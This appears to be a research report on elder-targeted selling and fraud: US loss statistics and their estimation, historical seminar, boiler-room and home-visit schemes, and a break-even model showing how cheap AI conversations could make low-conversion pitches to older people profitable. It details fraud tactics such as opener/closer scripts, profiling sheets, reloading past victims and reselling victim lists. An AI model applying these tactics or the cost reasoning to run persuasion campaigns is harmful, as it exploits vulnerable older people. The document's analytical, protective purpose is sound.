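# How Falling Costs of AI Persuasion Change Sales Practices Aimed at Older People

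## What elder-targeted selling is and how much older people lose

Elder-targeted selling is selling that picks out older people as buyers. It includes ordinary marketing, such as an advertisement for hearing aids, as well as high-pressure sales and fraud. An older consumer here means a person aged 60 or over, a threshold that comes from US law. The Elder Abuse Prevention and Prosecution Act of 2017 takes its definition of "elder" from the Social Security Act, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, uses the same age in the yearly report that the 2017 Act requires. The threshold is crude because it groups a 61-year-old who works full time with a 90-year-old with dementia, and some of the figures below are quite different for people over 80.

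Selling to older people by pressure or deception has mostly depended on persuasion labour, the work of people paid to get others to agree to something. Telephone callers, home visitors and hosts of free-meal seminars do this work. AI systems can now hold many of the same conversations for cents. Estimating the effect requires knowing which sales are abusive and how much older people lose to them now.

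### Lawful persuasion, unfair sales and fraud

Everyday selling to older people is lawful persuasion. For example, an insurance agent calls a 67-year-old who asked for a quote. The agent gives her name and the insurer's, describes the policy accurately and argues for it as well as she can.

An unfair or unsuitable sale usually involves a real product and often a licensed seller, but the seller wears the buyer down or sells something that leaves the buyer worse off. Suppose the same agent, without saying anything false, persuades an 84-year-old to put most of his savings into a deferred annuity, which pays an income years later and charges heavily for early withdrawal. The sale is unsuitable because he expects to need the money for a care home next year.

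Fraud involves lying about things that matter to the buyer. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) describes a lawsuit against the operators of "Accelerated Debt", a debt-relief programme that the agency alleges mainly targeted older people. According to the complaint, the sellers falsely promised to cut debts by 75% or more and posed as banks, card issuers and government agencies.

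Roughly speaking, Section 5 of the US FTC Act bans deceptive practices, which are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters to the purchase. It also bans unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. Criminal fraud also requires intent to deceive. Separate rules, mostly for securities and insurance, cover whether a product suits its buyer.

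The same sales method can be lawful, abusive or fraudulent, depending on how the seller uses it. The insurance agent's telephone call is lawful if she tells the truth and accepts a refusal. It becomes abusive if she rings six times a day, and fraudulent if she claims to be calling from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65. In a June release on imposter scams, the FTC (2026) named MediaAlpha, which it had accused of posing as the government to sell health insurance.

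Some FTC cases concern how a company advertises an ordinary, legal product. Gravity Defyer could legally advertise its shoes to people with sore joints, but the FTC objected to the phrase "clinically proven" because it said the company lacked reliable scientific evidence for it. The settlement included a $175,000 penalty for the owner. The agency's case against Greystar, which manages rental housing including homes for older people, concerned compulsory fees that the company allegedly added to the advertised rent.

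This overlap matters for any estimate of cost because an hour of a caller's time costs about the same whether the caller is honest or not. A cheap substitute for that hour therefore helps honest agents, pushy ones and thieves alike. The penalty a seller can expect does differ, and it depends on detectability, the chance that a buyer, bystander, company or authority notices an abusive practice and can prove it.

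### Why sellers seek out older buyers, and how easily older people are deceived

Sellers target older people mainly for their money. Baby boomers, now aged 62 to 80, hold about 51% of US wealth, compared with 26% for Generation X and 11% for millennials, according to *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026). Much of that wealth is in retirement savings and home equity, which a seller can turn into one large payment. Retired people are also more likely to be home when a seller calls or visits. Some are lonely and welcome the conversation, and some have trouble following a complicated offer or remembering what they recently agreed to.

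The complaint data contain an indirect sign of that last problem. The FTC found that in 2024 someone else, such as an adult child, filed about 16% of the reports concerning people aged 80 and over, compared with under 4% for people in their sixties. The median loss in the reports filed on behalf of the older group was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for that group as a whole. Relatives may have filed because the victim could not, but they may also just be more likely to report a large loss.

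Most older people are not easy to deceive, though. About 74% of the fraud reports that older adults filed in 2024 came from people who had spotted the scam and lost no money. Many of these reports were about callers who claimed to be from Medicare, Amazon or a bank. The FTC's next report, issued on October 19, 2026, showed a similar pattern for 2025. Adjusted for population, people over 60 were 14% less likely than people aged 18 to 59 to report losing money, according to Almazora (2026), in *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*.

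The 14% figure is limited evidence because it comes from complaints, which people choose to file, and the comparison includes only complainants who give an age. Only about 46% of fraud reports in 2025 included an age (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). If 42% of older complainants gave their age and 49% of younger ones did, that difference alone would produce a 14% gap between two groups with identical losses. There is some reason to suspect such a difference. When a redesign made the FTC's reporting website easier to use, reports increased, most of all among older adults, and fewer people left out their age, according to two economists the agency cites. The FTC says the low loss rate may mean that older people are better at avoiding scams or that they are more willing to report the ones they avoid.

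Older people as a group do not seem easier to take money from than younger people, but those who do lose money lose more, and certain pitches work on them unusually well. Almazora reported that in the 2025 data, older adults were 324% more likely than younger ones to report a loss to a technical-support scam, 112% more likely for prizes and sweepstakes, and 48% more likely for romance scams. The median loss was about $900 for everyone over 60 and $2,000 for those over 80. A seller who reaches enough people can make money even if most of them refuse.

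### What the loss figures count

Fraud losses that people aged 60 and over reported to the FTC grew fivefold, from about $600 million in 2020 to $3.0 billion in 2025, according to Rijo. They rose every year in between, reaching $1.6 billion in 2022 and $2.4 billion in 2024. These totals come from Consumer Sentinel, the FTC's complaint database, which also includes reports from other agencies and companies. They cover fraud by any route, including telephone, post and social media.

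Very large losses account for most of the growth. The FTC broke down the number of older adults' loss reports by size:

| Reported loss | Reports in 2020 | Reports in 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 60,930 | 84,776 | 39% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 6,965 | 19,679 | 183% |
| Over $100,000 | 1,136 | 5,125 | 351% |

By 2025, the number of older adults reporting losses over $100,000 had reached 6,769. These reports made up 6% of older adults' loss reports and 70% of the money they reported losing. Investment scams, romance scams and impersonation are common among losses of this size, and these schemes tend to need long conversations.

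The FBI's totals are higher. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded nearly $4.9 billion in losses for people over 60 in 2024, according to *FBI: Older Americans Lost a Record $4.9 Billion Through Fraud in 2024* by AARP, the membership organisation for older Americans. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses for 2025 at $7.7 billion, up 59%, based on 201,266 complaints. The FTC leaves IC3 complaints out of its older-adult totals because the two agencies record age in different bands. Adding the two totals would still double-count some losses, since some people complain to both agencies.

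The FBI's figure also includes substantial losses that do not come from selling, such as $324 million from breaches of personal data and $568 million from business email compromise, in which criminals hijack or imitate an email account to divert payments. An older person who reports a loss from business email compromise may be reporting it for an employer. The categories closest to selling are investment fraud, at $3.5 billion, and fake technical or customer support, at $1.0 billion, which together make up about 59% of the total.

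Published averages can also be misleading. AARP gives an average loss of $83,000 for 2024 and the FBI gives $38,500 for 2025, but total losses rose by more than half between those years. The 2025 figure is total losses divided by all complaints, including those with no loss. Calculated the same way, the 2024 average is about $33,000.

The Justice Department's elder fraud and abuse cases over the past year involved nearly $4.8 billion that 712 defendants allegedly stole or tried to steal, according to *DOJ: Elder fraud cases tied to nearly $4.8B in losses, 711,000 victims* (Williams, 2026). This total is easy to confuse with the figures above, but it covers only the department's nearly 350 criminal and civil cases and includes money that nobody lost.

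No official figure reconciles these counts. In April 2025, GAO, Congress's audit agency, recommended that the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau agree on a definition of scams and produce one government-wide estimate of how many people scams affect. The FBI and the FTC objected, arguing in part that their legal mandates differ.

### Why estimates of the true loss vary so much

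Most fraud victims never complain to an authority, and the FTC tries to correct for this. It estimates that older adults lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024, and between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025.

The high estimate for 2024 uses a study by the FTC economist Devesh Raval, who checked which customers in the records from nine FTC cases appeared in the complaint database. In cases where the average loss was under $1,000, 2.0% of customers had complained, compared with 6.7% in cases where it was higher. Using the losses in its database for all ages, the FTC divided the $154 million in losses under $1,000 by 0.02 and the $12.6 billion in larger losses by 0.067. The result was $195.9 billion, of which it attributed $81.5 billion to older adults. It assumed that complainants who gave no age had the same age mix as others with similar losses.

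The estimate is weakest for losses of $10,000 or more, which make up most of the money lost, because none of the nine cases had an average loss that large. People who lose their life savings may be much more likely to report it, or shame may keep them quiet. For its low estimate, the FTC assumed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had complained, and it did not change the rates for smaller losses.

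The total depends heavily on the assumed share of large-loss victims who complain. Both ends of the range treat losses below $10,000 the same way, so the $71.4 billion gap between them comes from larger losses. It implies that older people reported about $5.1 billion in losses of $10,000 or more. This exceeds the $2.4 billion headline figure because the calculation includes some FBI complaints and a share of the reports that gave no age. Smaller losses contribute about $5 billion at either end, while large ones contribute $5.1 billion at the low end and $77 billion at the high end. If one in five large-loss victims complained, the total would be about $31 billion.

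Neither end of the FTC's range looks like a sensible best guess. The low end assumes that every large loss is reported, which is surely false, and the high end uses a 6.7% reporting rate that comes from frauds of a different size. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates about $55 billion for 2025 by multiplying the FBI's total by 7.1, because a 2017 government survey found that about 14% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. That estimate falls inside the FTC's range, but it applies one reporting rate to losses of every size and includes the non-sales crimes in the FBI's data. The federation has also published an estimate of $119 billion, which covers all ages and is unrelated to the FTC's $119.5 billion for people over 60.

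### Harm outside the fraud figures

Nearly all of these numbers describe fraud, so the 84-year-old with the unsuitable annuity would probably appear in none of them. The FBI defines investment fraud as a deceptive practice that induces purchases on the basis of false information, and the agent told him nothing false. The FTC separates "other consumer problems" from fraud and leaves them out of its loss totals for older adults. In 2025 it counted nearly 1.9 million reports of these other problems and just over 3 million of fraud. He might complain to a state insurance regulator, but more likely he would not realise for some time that anything was wrong, and the insurer would record the sale as ordinary revenue.

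The fraud totals therefore don't match what older people lose to elder-targeted selling. They include losses from hacked accounts and stolen data. None of the figures above measures losses from lawful but harmful sales, and there is no good reason to assume those losses are small. We can also learn little about AI from the totals so far. The FTC's latest report has no data on scams that use AI, as Novak pointed out, and the FBI didn't start counting complaints that mention it until 2025.

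### When the salesperson's time stops being the main cost

In this report, a contact is one attempt to sell to one person, by call, message, visit or event. The cost per contact is everything the seller spends on that attempt, including wages, data, telephone charges and expected penalties. The conversion rate is the share of contacts that end in a sale, and the margin is what the seller keeps from one sale before selling costs. The break-even rate is the cost per contact divided by the margin, which is the conversion rate at which the seller's margins just cover its selling costs.

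Each sales contact has had a minimum cost because a person had to do the talking. Even the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, which the FBI says use trafficked people as forced labour for cryptocurrency investment fraud, need someone to conduct the conversations. It is unclear what will happen when the salesperson's time is no longer the main cost.

In a hypothetical example where a sale leaves a margin of $500, a seller who spends $5 per contact needs one buyer per 100 contacts to break even. At five cents per contact, one buyer per 10,000 is enough. A pitch that only one older person in 2,000 accepts would therefore become profitable when the cost fell from $5 to five cents. If the pitch is fraudulent, each buyer might lose well under $1,000, and in the cases Raval studied, only about one in fifty victims of losses that size complained.

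## How seminars, telephone rooms and home visits worked

The $5 cost per contact in that example is made up. Finding the real figure requires knowing what the paid staff did, since an AI that could only deliver a pitch would take over a small part of their work. For each of the older practices, an analyst needs to know who did the selling, how they were paid, how they found buyers, what they said and what ended the operation. American regulators inspected investment seminars closely, but most of the detail about telephone rooms and home visits comes from operations bad enough to end in court. Lawful high-pressure selling is much less well documented.

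### Free-meal investment seminars

At a free-meal seminar, a financial adviser invites older people to a hotel, restaurant or golf club, feeds them and gives a talk about retirement. Between April 2006 and June 2007, regulators carried out 110 examinations of firms that held these seminars. The examiners came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and the state regulators in the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA). Their joint report, *Protecting Senior Investors* (2007), covers seven states with many retirees.

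Most of the firms were small and local or regional. The speaker was usually an adviser who hoped to open accounts for the guests and earn commissions or account fees. Mutual funds, insurers and other product sponsors frequently reimbursed the cost of the room, food and advertising. One firm took more than $1 million a year from the insurers whose annuities it sold, but told customers only that it "may" receive such payments. A representative at another firm sent the same restaurant bill to several fund companies and collected the full amount from each.

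Firms found seminar guests through local newspapers, mass mailings and email. The SEC's *"Free Lunch" Investment Seminar Examinations Uncover Widespread Problems, Perils for Older Investors* (2007) cites research by FINRA's education foundation, which found that 78% of older people had received an invitation and 60% had received six or more in three years. Some invitations were limited to an age range, such as 60 to 85. Others barred lawyers, accountants and rival advisers, or charged them as much as $1,000 to attend, which kept away the people best able to recognise a bad product.

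At a typical seminar, guests filled in a card with their name, telephone number and financial interests, then watched a slide show over drinks. The host usually served the food only after the talk, once staff had collected the cards, and gave out door prizes last so that people would stay. During the event, the adviser judged which guests seemed likely to buy. Much of the selling took place afterwards, in telephone calls and private meetings. One firm's record of who had booked a meeting listed people who had apparently come only for the lunch as "clowns". Another firm employed an older customer part time to stand up at its seminars and praise it, without mentioning that it paid him.

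| Finding | Examinations (of 110) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The event was a sales presentation | 110 | 100% |
| Weak supervision by the firm | 65 | 59% |
| Possibly misleading or exaggerated advertising | 63 | 57% (50% in the press release) |
| Possibly unsuitable recommendations | 25 | 23% |
| Signs of possible fraud | 14 | 13% |
| No problems found | 5 | 4% |

Selling at a seminar is legal, but many invitations had promised an educational workshop with no selling, which is the complaint behind the first row. The press release gives the advertising figure as half, but the full report's count of 63 is 57%. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, said that more than a third of the seminars involved unsuitable recommendations or outright fraud. He seems to have added the 25 and 14 examinations in those two categories, which gives more than a third only if no more than two examinations found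 both.

These percentages don't describe free-meal seminars in general, because the regulators chose firms that looked risky from their advertisements, complaints and disciplinary records. The average seminar was probably better. The regulators also had no data on how many seminars took place.

Some of the possibly unsuitable sales closely resemble the earlier example of the 84-year-old who bought a deferred annuity. At one firm, 66% of a sample of variable annuity buyers had given up an existing annuity to buy the new one. Most of them expected to need the money within five years, although these contracts usually charge for withdrawals in the first seven years. At another firm, an adviser persuaded dozens of older people to borrow against the full value of their homes to buy life insurance linked to a market index.

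The practice continued after the examinations. Regulators sent letters to 86 firms asking them to correct problems and kept 25 examinations under review for possible further action. InvestmentNews' *Regulators target free lunches for elderly clientele* reports that Kevin Goodman, an SEC official, later said examiners had seen a strong correlation between free-lunch seminars and sales of high-commission products. He added that there was nothing inherently wrong with a marketing lunch.

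### Telephone rooms

Telephone rooms, which investigators call boiler rooms, put a group of callers in one office to pitch prizes, investments or charitable donations to strangers. Edward Gould ran three companies of this kind in Las Vegas and pleaded guilty in 1995 to 51 counts of racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering. He explained the business to senators in March 1996, three weeks before his sentencing. The Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Telescams Exposed* (1996) contains the transcript. He had reasons to please the senators, so his figures are best treated as rough.

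Gould said his first company took in about $90,000 a week and his second about $70,000. The third took in more than $1.9 million in six months. He never employed more than 30 people. He divided the callers into two groups. Fronters, mostly newcomers reading from a script, called people who had never bought from a telephone seller and could charge them no more than $900. They earned up to 35% of the sale. Reloaders called people who had already paid, could charge them any price, and could take home $5,000 to $15,000 a week.

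The people the fronters called had usually posted back a card about a prize. A broker sent out the cards and sold the replies to telephone rooms for about $1 each, and Gould said most of the people who replied were older. He lost money on the fronters' sales once he had paid their commission, the broker and a telephone bill of $40,000 to $100,000 a month. The sales were still worth making because each produced a customer who had received something in the post and would trust the next caller, who might ask for $3,000 or $10,000. A break-even rate based only on first sales would have made a very profitable business look unprofitable.

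Customers bought overpriced vitamins or skin cream for a chance at a grand prize, usually a car. Everyone received a "diamond" bracelet that cost Gould between $7 and $28. The car, which cost him $7,500 at most, went only to someone who had already paid one company $75,000 or more.

Much of this happened under a state licence. Nevada officials approved the script, and the state took 6% of the company's gross receipts. The approved script contained no lies, but callers departed from it. Gould gives the example of a caller who says, "God willing, you're going to get that car," which the customer hears as a promise. State rules allowed one sale per customer every 30 days, so reloaders rang in the weeks between just to say hello, which took up paid time and brought in no sales that day. Threats, such as to tell the customer's husband or wife about the spending, tended to start around the fifth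 to eighth purchase, when the customer's credit cards had reached their limits.

Other telephone rooms split the work between an opener, who prepared the prospect, and a closer, who took over to get the commitment or the money. In *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud*, Shadel and Pak (2007) examined forms called open sheets that police had seized in raids. The opener rang first, mainly to ask questions, and wrote down the person's age, marital status, income, credit cards, past prize wins and level of excitement. The closer then rang with a pitch based on the answers. One opener wrote in the margin: "Husband died of cancer- ask to donate to cancer society."

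When a customer stopped buying, or the room closed, the owner sold the customer's name to other sellers, along with any details callers had gathered. Gould had a list of about 80,000 people, with ages, past spending and bank account numbers for some of them. The committee's chairman put the resale price at $5 to $20 a name. Gould would not sell names while he could still profit from them, because 30 other telemarketers would then start calling the same people. Some rooms, including his own, specialised in "recovery", which meant charging past victims for help getting their money back. A 92-year-old Californian who had already lost $180,000 paid another $5,250 to a man who offered this service, according to the Justice Department's *Volunteer Retirees Go Undercover to Help Snare Dishonest Telemarketers* (1995).

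### Senior Sentinel and the recordings

The Las Vegas Sun reported that telephone rooms were hard to prosecute because callers used false names and moved around, and many victims were too ill or frightened to travel to a trial. An FBI undercover operation called Disconnect identified 123 illegal businesses and led to about 240 arrests in 1993, but some sellers moved to other states and carried on.

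Operation Senior Sentinel, which began the same year, avoided the problem by having other people take victims' calls. The FBI obtained the use of victims' phone lines and passed incoming calls to volunteers recruited through AARP, or to serving and retired agents, who posed as the victims and recorded the pitches. Staff in San Diego catalogued the tapes for use in other investigations. The Iowa attorney general's office had tried the idea first, but this was the first federal operation in which older people worked undercover to record sales pitches, according to the Justice Department (1998).

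On December 7, 1995, the Justice Department announced more than 400 arrests, but this was a forecast for the day. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington State, counted 277 arrests in 15 states that day and 391 over the whole operation, which fits the department's figure of 114 earlier arrests. Las Vegas accounted for 138 of the day's arrests. The FTC also brought civil cases against five telemarketers. A later operation, Double Barrel, continued the undercover work, and by then the department and its partners had more than 12,000 recordings.

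The method relied on sellers repeatedly calling past victims. Attorney General Janet Reno said that victims commonly received five or more sales calls a day after their first purchase, so a volunteer on a victim's line did not have to wait long. Sellers who never called the same person twice and never bought a list of past victims would have been much harder to catch this way.

The authorities also used the lists to warn people. From 1998, volunteers at an FBI call centre in Los Angeles rang people named on lists seized from telephone rooms. Verizon describes a similar effort in Pennsylvania, where more than 100 volunteers were to call thousands of people on what the trade called "mooch lists".

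Officials said at the time that fraudulent telephone selling cost Americans $40 billion a year, and senators at the 1996 hearing also quoted $60 billion. Neither figure looks reliable. Shadel and Pak, citing research from 1995, give the same $40 billion as the yearly total taken by scams of all kinds, so it may never have referred to telephone selling alone.

Researchers also studied the recordings. Shadel and Pak, who both worked for AARP, analyzed 128 tapes that 12 law enforcement agencies made between 1995 and 2003. They looked for 12 persuasion tactics from the psychology literature and found 1,112 uses of them, or nearly nine per call, according to a summary of their results. The most common, with 249 uses, was "phantom fixation", in which the caller tempts the person with something they cannot yet have, such as a lottery win. In a larger project for AARP and FINRA, researchers transcribed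 and coded more than 300 tapes, according to the Stanford Center on Longevity.

These counts show what callers tried but not what worked, because the person answering was an investigator and no call could produce a real sale. The agencies had also taken over the telephone numbers of people who had already lost money, and callers may have spoken quite differently to someone new. The tapes are still good evidence that sellers adapted the pitch to the person, since Shadel and Pak found this across many calls from different sources.

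The researchers also surveyed 80 victims of lottery fraud and 80 of investment fraud, nearly all of whom had been identified as victims beforehand. Depending on how the question was worded, only 14% to 56% of the lottery group and 10% to 20% of the investment group acknowledged having been defrauded. Investment victims were more likely than the general population to be married men with degrees and did better on questions about finance, while lottery victims were more likely to be widows living alone on low incomes. A single profile of the vulnerable older buyer would therefore have missed one of the groups.

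### Toyota Shoji's home visits in Japan

Toyota Shoji, a Japanese company unrelated to the carmaker, sold gold certificates in people's homes from 1981 until it went bankrupt in July 1985. The bankruptcy trustee sued former sales staff to recover their commissions, and the judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, describes their work in unusual detail.

The customer agreed to buy gold bars and immediately leased them back to the company for one or five years. The company paid "rent" of 10% a year on the one-year contract and 15% on the five-year contract, with the first payment up front. The customer received a paper certificate. Most customers believed the company was storing their gold, but it held very little.

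Women known as telephone ladies rang households at random. When someone showed interest, they filled in a form much like an American open sheet, noting who else lived there and when they would be home, who controlled the family's money and whether they owned the house. A salesperson then visited, usually from around midday, chatted until the customer relaxed, and brought up savings and then gold. Salespeople were expected to talk for at least five hours before giving up. If the customer wavered, the salesperson might ring the office and act out a conversation with a manager about gold that was nearly sold out. Training took a week to ten days, and staff memorised the pitch by rehearsing it on each other.

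The trustee said that the company's staff targeted older people and housewives who were at home alone. Some of the defendants said that the calls were random and that the company had told callers to leave out anyone over 70. The court's findings fit the trustee's account better. The telephone ladies always had to find out whether customers aged 70 and over, or in their early twenties, had money available, which would have been pointless if they were skipping the older group.

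Sales staff earned a fixed salary plus commission. From late 1984 the commission was 12% of monthly sales above ¥4 million, with one-year contracts counting for half. Someone who sold ¥10 million of five-year contracts in a month would have earned ¥720,000 on top of salary. Managers received a share of their teams' sales and a ¥60,000 prize for each day the branch met its quota. Renewals also counted towards commission, and the trustee described staff wearing down customers who asked for their gold back, sending a more senior colleague each time the last one failed to persuade them.

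Published totals for the Toyota Shoji case range from ¥12 billion to ¥200 billion, and the court record supports the higher figure. In 1993 the Osaka District Court found that the company had taken in about ¥202.2 billion and used about ¥55 billion of it to repay customers. The ruling is quoted in 消費者委員会's *過去の消費者被害事件について* (2022), a digest of past cases from the Japanese government's Consumer Commission. The commission's *消費者法分野におけるルール形成の在り方等検討ワーキング・グループ報告書 概要* (2023) gives 29,000 victims, ¥200 billion in losses and an average of ¥6.9 million per victim. The ¥200 billion is best understood as money taken in, of which about ¥147 billion had not been repaid by the time of the bankruptcy.

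The trustee's accounts also allow a rough estimate of the cost of selling. Over four accounting periods, staff pay took 37.4% of the money that came in after repayments, and all operating expenses together took 55.9%. If staff pay took the same 37.4% of the ¥147 billion, it came to about ¥55 billion, or ¥1.9 million per victim. This estimate could be quite inaccurate, because the accounts may not cover the final months and the count of 29,000 victims may leave out some customers who got their money back. Even so, paying staff to persuade customers seems to have taken roughly a quarter of what the average customer handed over.

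The trustee used an example to show that this expense made collapse certain. Of ¥1 million paid for a five-year contract, about ¥559,000 went on expenses and ¥150,000 went back to the customer as the first year's rent. The remainder, less than ¥300,000, would have had to earn over 60% a year to cover the later rent and return the principal. The company survived only by signing new customers faster than old contracts came due.

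By the trustee's account, newspapers were questioning the scheme in 1981 and naming the company in 1983, members of parliament raised it repeatedly from October 1983, and groups of lawyers filed criminal complaints. The company still went on selling until 1985, when it had 60 branches and offices and, by former employees' estimates, 7,000 to 8,000 staff. The 1993 ruling, in a suit against the state, found that neither the police agency nor the four ministries involved had acted unlawfully by not stopping it. A law passed in 1986 in response to the case required sellers in deposit schemes of this kind to give customers written explanations before they signed.

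### Coach trips in Germany and health lectures in China

Sellers have also gathered older people into groups away from home. Germans call one version a *Kaffeefahrt*, or coffee trip. An invitation arrives by post, promising a prize or a cheap day out with a meal. A coach takes the guests, mostly pensioners, to an inn or hall some distance away, where a presenter spends several hours selling goods like blankets, cookware or food supplements. The guests depend on the coach to get home, so leaving early is difficult.

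Under European Union law, people who buy something on a trader's excursion can cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, much as they can after a doorstep sale. That right is of limited use when the organiser's only address is a post office box. In May 2022 Germany banned the sale of food supplements, medical devices and financial products at these travelling sales events. It also required organisers to notify the authorities four weeks ahead and raised the maximum fine to €10,000.

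In China the equivalent event is a health lecture. Staff attract older people with a free check-up or small gifts such as eggs, and a supposed expert claims that a supplement can treat illnesses. Young salespeople keep in touch afterwards, sometimes running errands for customers and calling them mother or father. The supplement may be legal, but presenting it as medicine makes the sale fraudulent. In January 2019, 13 government departments started a 100-day campaign against abuses in the health-product market, including this kind of selling.

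### Staff, cost and traces

The largest gap in the records is what sellers spent to reach each person. Investigators had little reason to work this out, and for most of these practices nobody has published a figure. Later investigators have to rely on the traces each practice left, and in each case the staff could also be witnesses.

| Practice | Staff needed | Cost per buyer reached | Traces left |
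|---|---|---|---|
| Free-meal seminars, US | An adviser to speak and follow up, plus a host; total numbers unknown | Unknown; product sponsors often paid | Invitations, contact cards, account forms, and sales literature that brokers had to keep for three years |
| Telephone rooms, US | Up to 30 in Gould's companies | Unknown; about $1 for a prospect's name, before wages and calls | Open sheets, lists of past buyers, card payments, approved scripts, undercover tapes |
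| Toyota Shoji home visits, Japan | 7,000 to 8,000 in all, by former employees' estimates | Unknown per visit; roughly ¥1.9 million in staff pay per victim | Certificates, telephone forms, commission records, company accounts |
| Coach trips, Germany | A presenter, a driver and helpers; total numbers unknown | Unknown | Posted invitations, coach and venue bookings, other guests |
| Health lectures, China | A speaker and a follow-up sales team; total numbers unknown | Unknown | Venue bookings, products in the home, other guests |

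## Working out what a sale costs with people and with AI

An analyst can fill this gap in the records by estimating the cost of a contact from wages, prices and the length of a conversation. The same method works for AI.

### Persuasion as paid work

In 1995 the economists Deirdre McCloskey and Arjo Klamer estimated that persuasion makes up a quarter of US GDP. They weighted each occupation by how much of the job consists of persuading people: 100% for lawyers, 75% for salespeople, managers and teachers, 50% for police officers and 25% for legal assistants. With those weights, persuasion took up the equivalent of 31.3 million of the 119.3 million jobs in 1993, or 26%. They estimated its share of GDP more loosely. Trade, finance, government and other sectors that involve a lot of talking produced 58% of output, and they judged that persuasion could plausibly account for a quarter of GDP.

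In *Revisiting McCloskey and Klamer after a quarter of a century*, a 2013 Australian Treasury paper, Antioch applied the same weights to later data and estimated that persuasion accounted for 29% of jobs in 2003 and 30% in 2009. He suggested that its share of GDP might by then be close to 30% as well.

The weights are guesses, since nobody measured how these people spent their time, and the result depends heavily on them. Lowering the 75% weight to 50% would cut the 1993 figure from 26% to 19%. Sales jobs supplied only about 28% of the persuasion work in 1993, or 7% of all employment. The estimate shows how much persuasion employers buy through wages, but not what one sale costs.

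### Wages, turnover and commission

Telephone selling has the clearest pay data. The median US telemarketer earned $17.04 an hour in 2025, according to *National Wages 41-9041.00* on O*NET OnLine, a US government database of occupations. The lowest-paid tenth earned $13.00 or less, and the best-paid tenth earned $24.21 or more.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 404,150 telemarketers in May 2003 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003*) and 81,580 in May 2023. Most of that 80% fall came before chatbots could hold a sales conversation, so do-not-call rules, recorded calls and overseas call centres are likelier causes than AI. The counts leave out callers abroad and presumably most people working in illegal telephone rooms.

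Turnover adds to the cost of staff. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends 41-9041.00* projects that the number of telemarketers will fall from 67,400 in 2024 to 52,500 in 2034, but that there will still be 6,500 job openings a year. Openings in a shrinking occupation come from people leaving it, so employers have to replace roughly one telemarketer in nine each year. Turnover at individual employers is probably higher, because someone who moves from one telephone sales job to another doesn't leave the occupation. Some sales staff stay much longer. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a median tenure of 25 months among 59 people who sold by live chat on 20 companies' websites.

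A week's training at the median telemarketing wage costs about $680. Spread over a worker's stay, that is $27 a month for someone who stays 25 months and $227, or about 8% of pay, for someone who leaves after three. Scripts keep training short, which may be one reason telephone rooms relied on them.

Many sellers also pay commission, as Gould and Toyota Shoji did. When Tannenbaum hired 24 salespeople for a simulated comparison, he paid them $32 an hour plus $8 for each closed deal to imitate normal sales incentives.

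Commission makes failed contacts cheaper for the owner because the salesperson bears part of the loss. It also discourages staff from spending time on people who probably won't buy. Suppose a caller earns only commission, at $100 per sale, but could earn $17.04 an hour in another job. Each ten-minute call then costs the caller $2.84 in lost wages, so the caller needs a sale about every 35 calls to match that wage. Unless the owner raises the commission, the caller has no reason to ring a group in which one person in 200 buys. AI costs the same per minute whoever answers, so it removes this limit on who gets called.

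Good closers seem to be scarce, though the evidence is indirect. Gould probably wouldn't have let his reloaders earn so much if newcomers could do their work. Tannenbaum also cites a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues on loan renewals, and its results imply that proficient workers sold about four times as much as inexperienced ones. But Toyota Shoji built a sales force of thousands with very little training, so it may have needed rare skill mainly for difficult cases, such as customers who wanted their gold back.

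### The break-even rate

Suppose a seller makes *n* contacts at a cost of *c* each, a share *r* of those contacted buy, and each sale leaves a margin *m*. The seller's profit is *n*(*rm* − *c*), which is zero at the break-even rate, *r* = *c*/*m*. Above that rate, each additional contact makes money on average, even if most people refuse.

Payments that depend on a sale come out of the margin. If the seller pays a salesperson *k* for each sale, the profit per contact is *r*(*m* − *k*) − *c* and the break-even rate rises to *c*/(*m* − *k*). The margin should also include what the buyer is likely to spend later, and Gould made his profit from that later spending.

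Suppose an adviser spends $6,000 on the room, food and invitations for a seminar with 40 guests, and earns a $6,000 commission on each product sold. The commission is the adviser's margin here, since the insurer or fund company pays it. Each guest costs $150, which is 2.5% of the commission, so the adviser breaks even with one sale among the 40 guests.

If a product sponsor paid half the bill, one sale in every two seminars would be enough. With no sponsor, counting 30 hours of the adviser's own time at $50 an hour would raise the required sales rate to 3.1%.

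A seminar that breaks even on average can still be risky. If each guest independently has a 2.5% chance of buying, 36% of seminars will end with no sale and a loss of $6,000, which may be part of why hosts pressed their guests so hard. The same $6,000 would pay for 100,000 AI conversations at six cents each. With a margin of $1,000 per sale and a break-even rate of 0.006%, the seller would expect six sales and have about a 1 in 400 chance of making none.

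### The stages of a sale, and which still need people

The cost per contact covers finding a likely buyer, making first contact, building trust, closing the sale, taking the payment and keeping the customer for next time. Older operations already gave these stages to different staff, and AI could take over some of them long before others.

The most detailed account of how many people each stage needs comes from research on fraud. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews, conducted between 2022 and 2025, with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 were more senior, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. They worked on "romance-baiting", in which the scammer befriends or courts someone by text message for weeks and then steers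 them to a fake cryptocurrency investment.

In one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% handled first contact and trust-building. The other 13% did the closing, management, money laundering and technical work. The researchers worked this out from floor plans that survivors drew and staffing data that the division's human resources staff confirmed. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, but it comes from a single division, and other types of fraud may divide the work differently.

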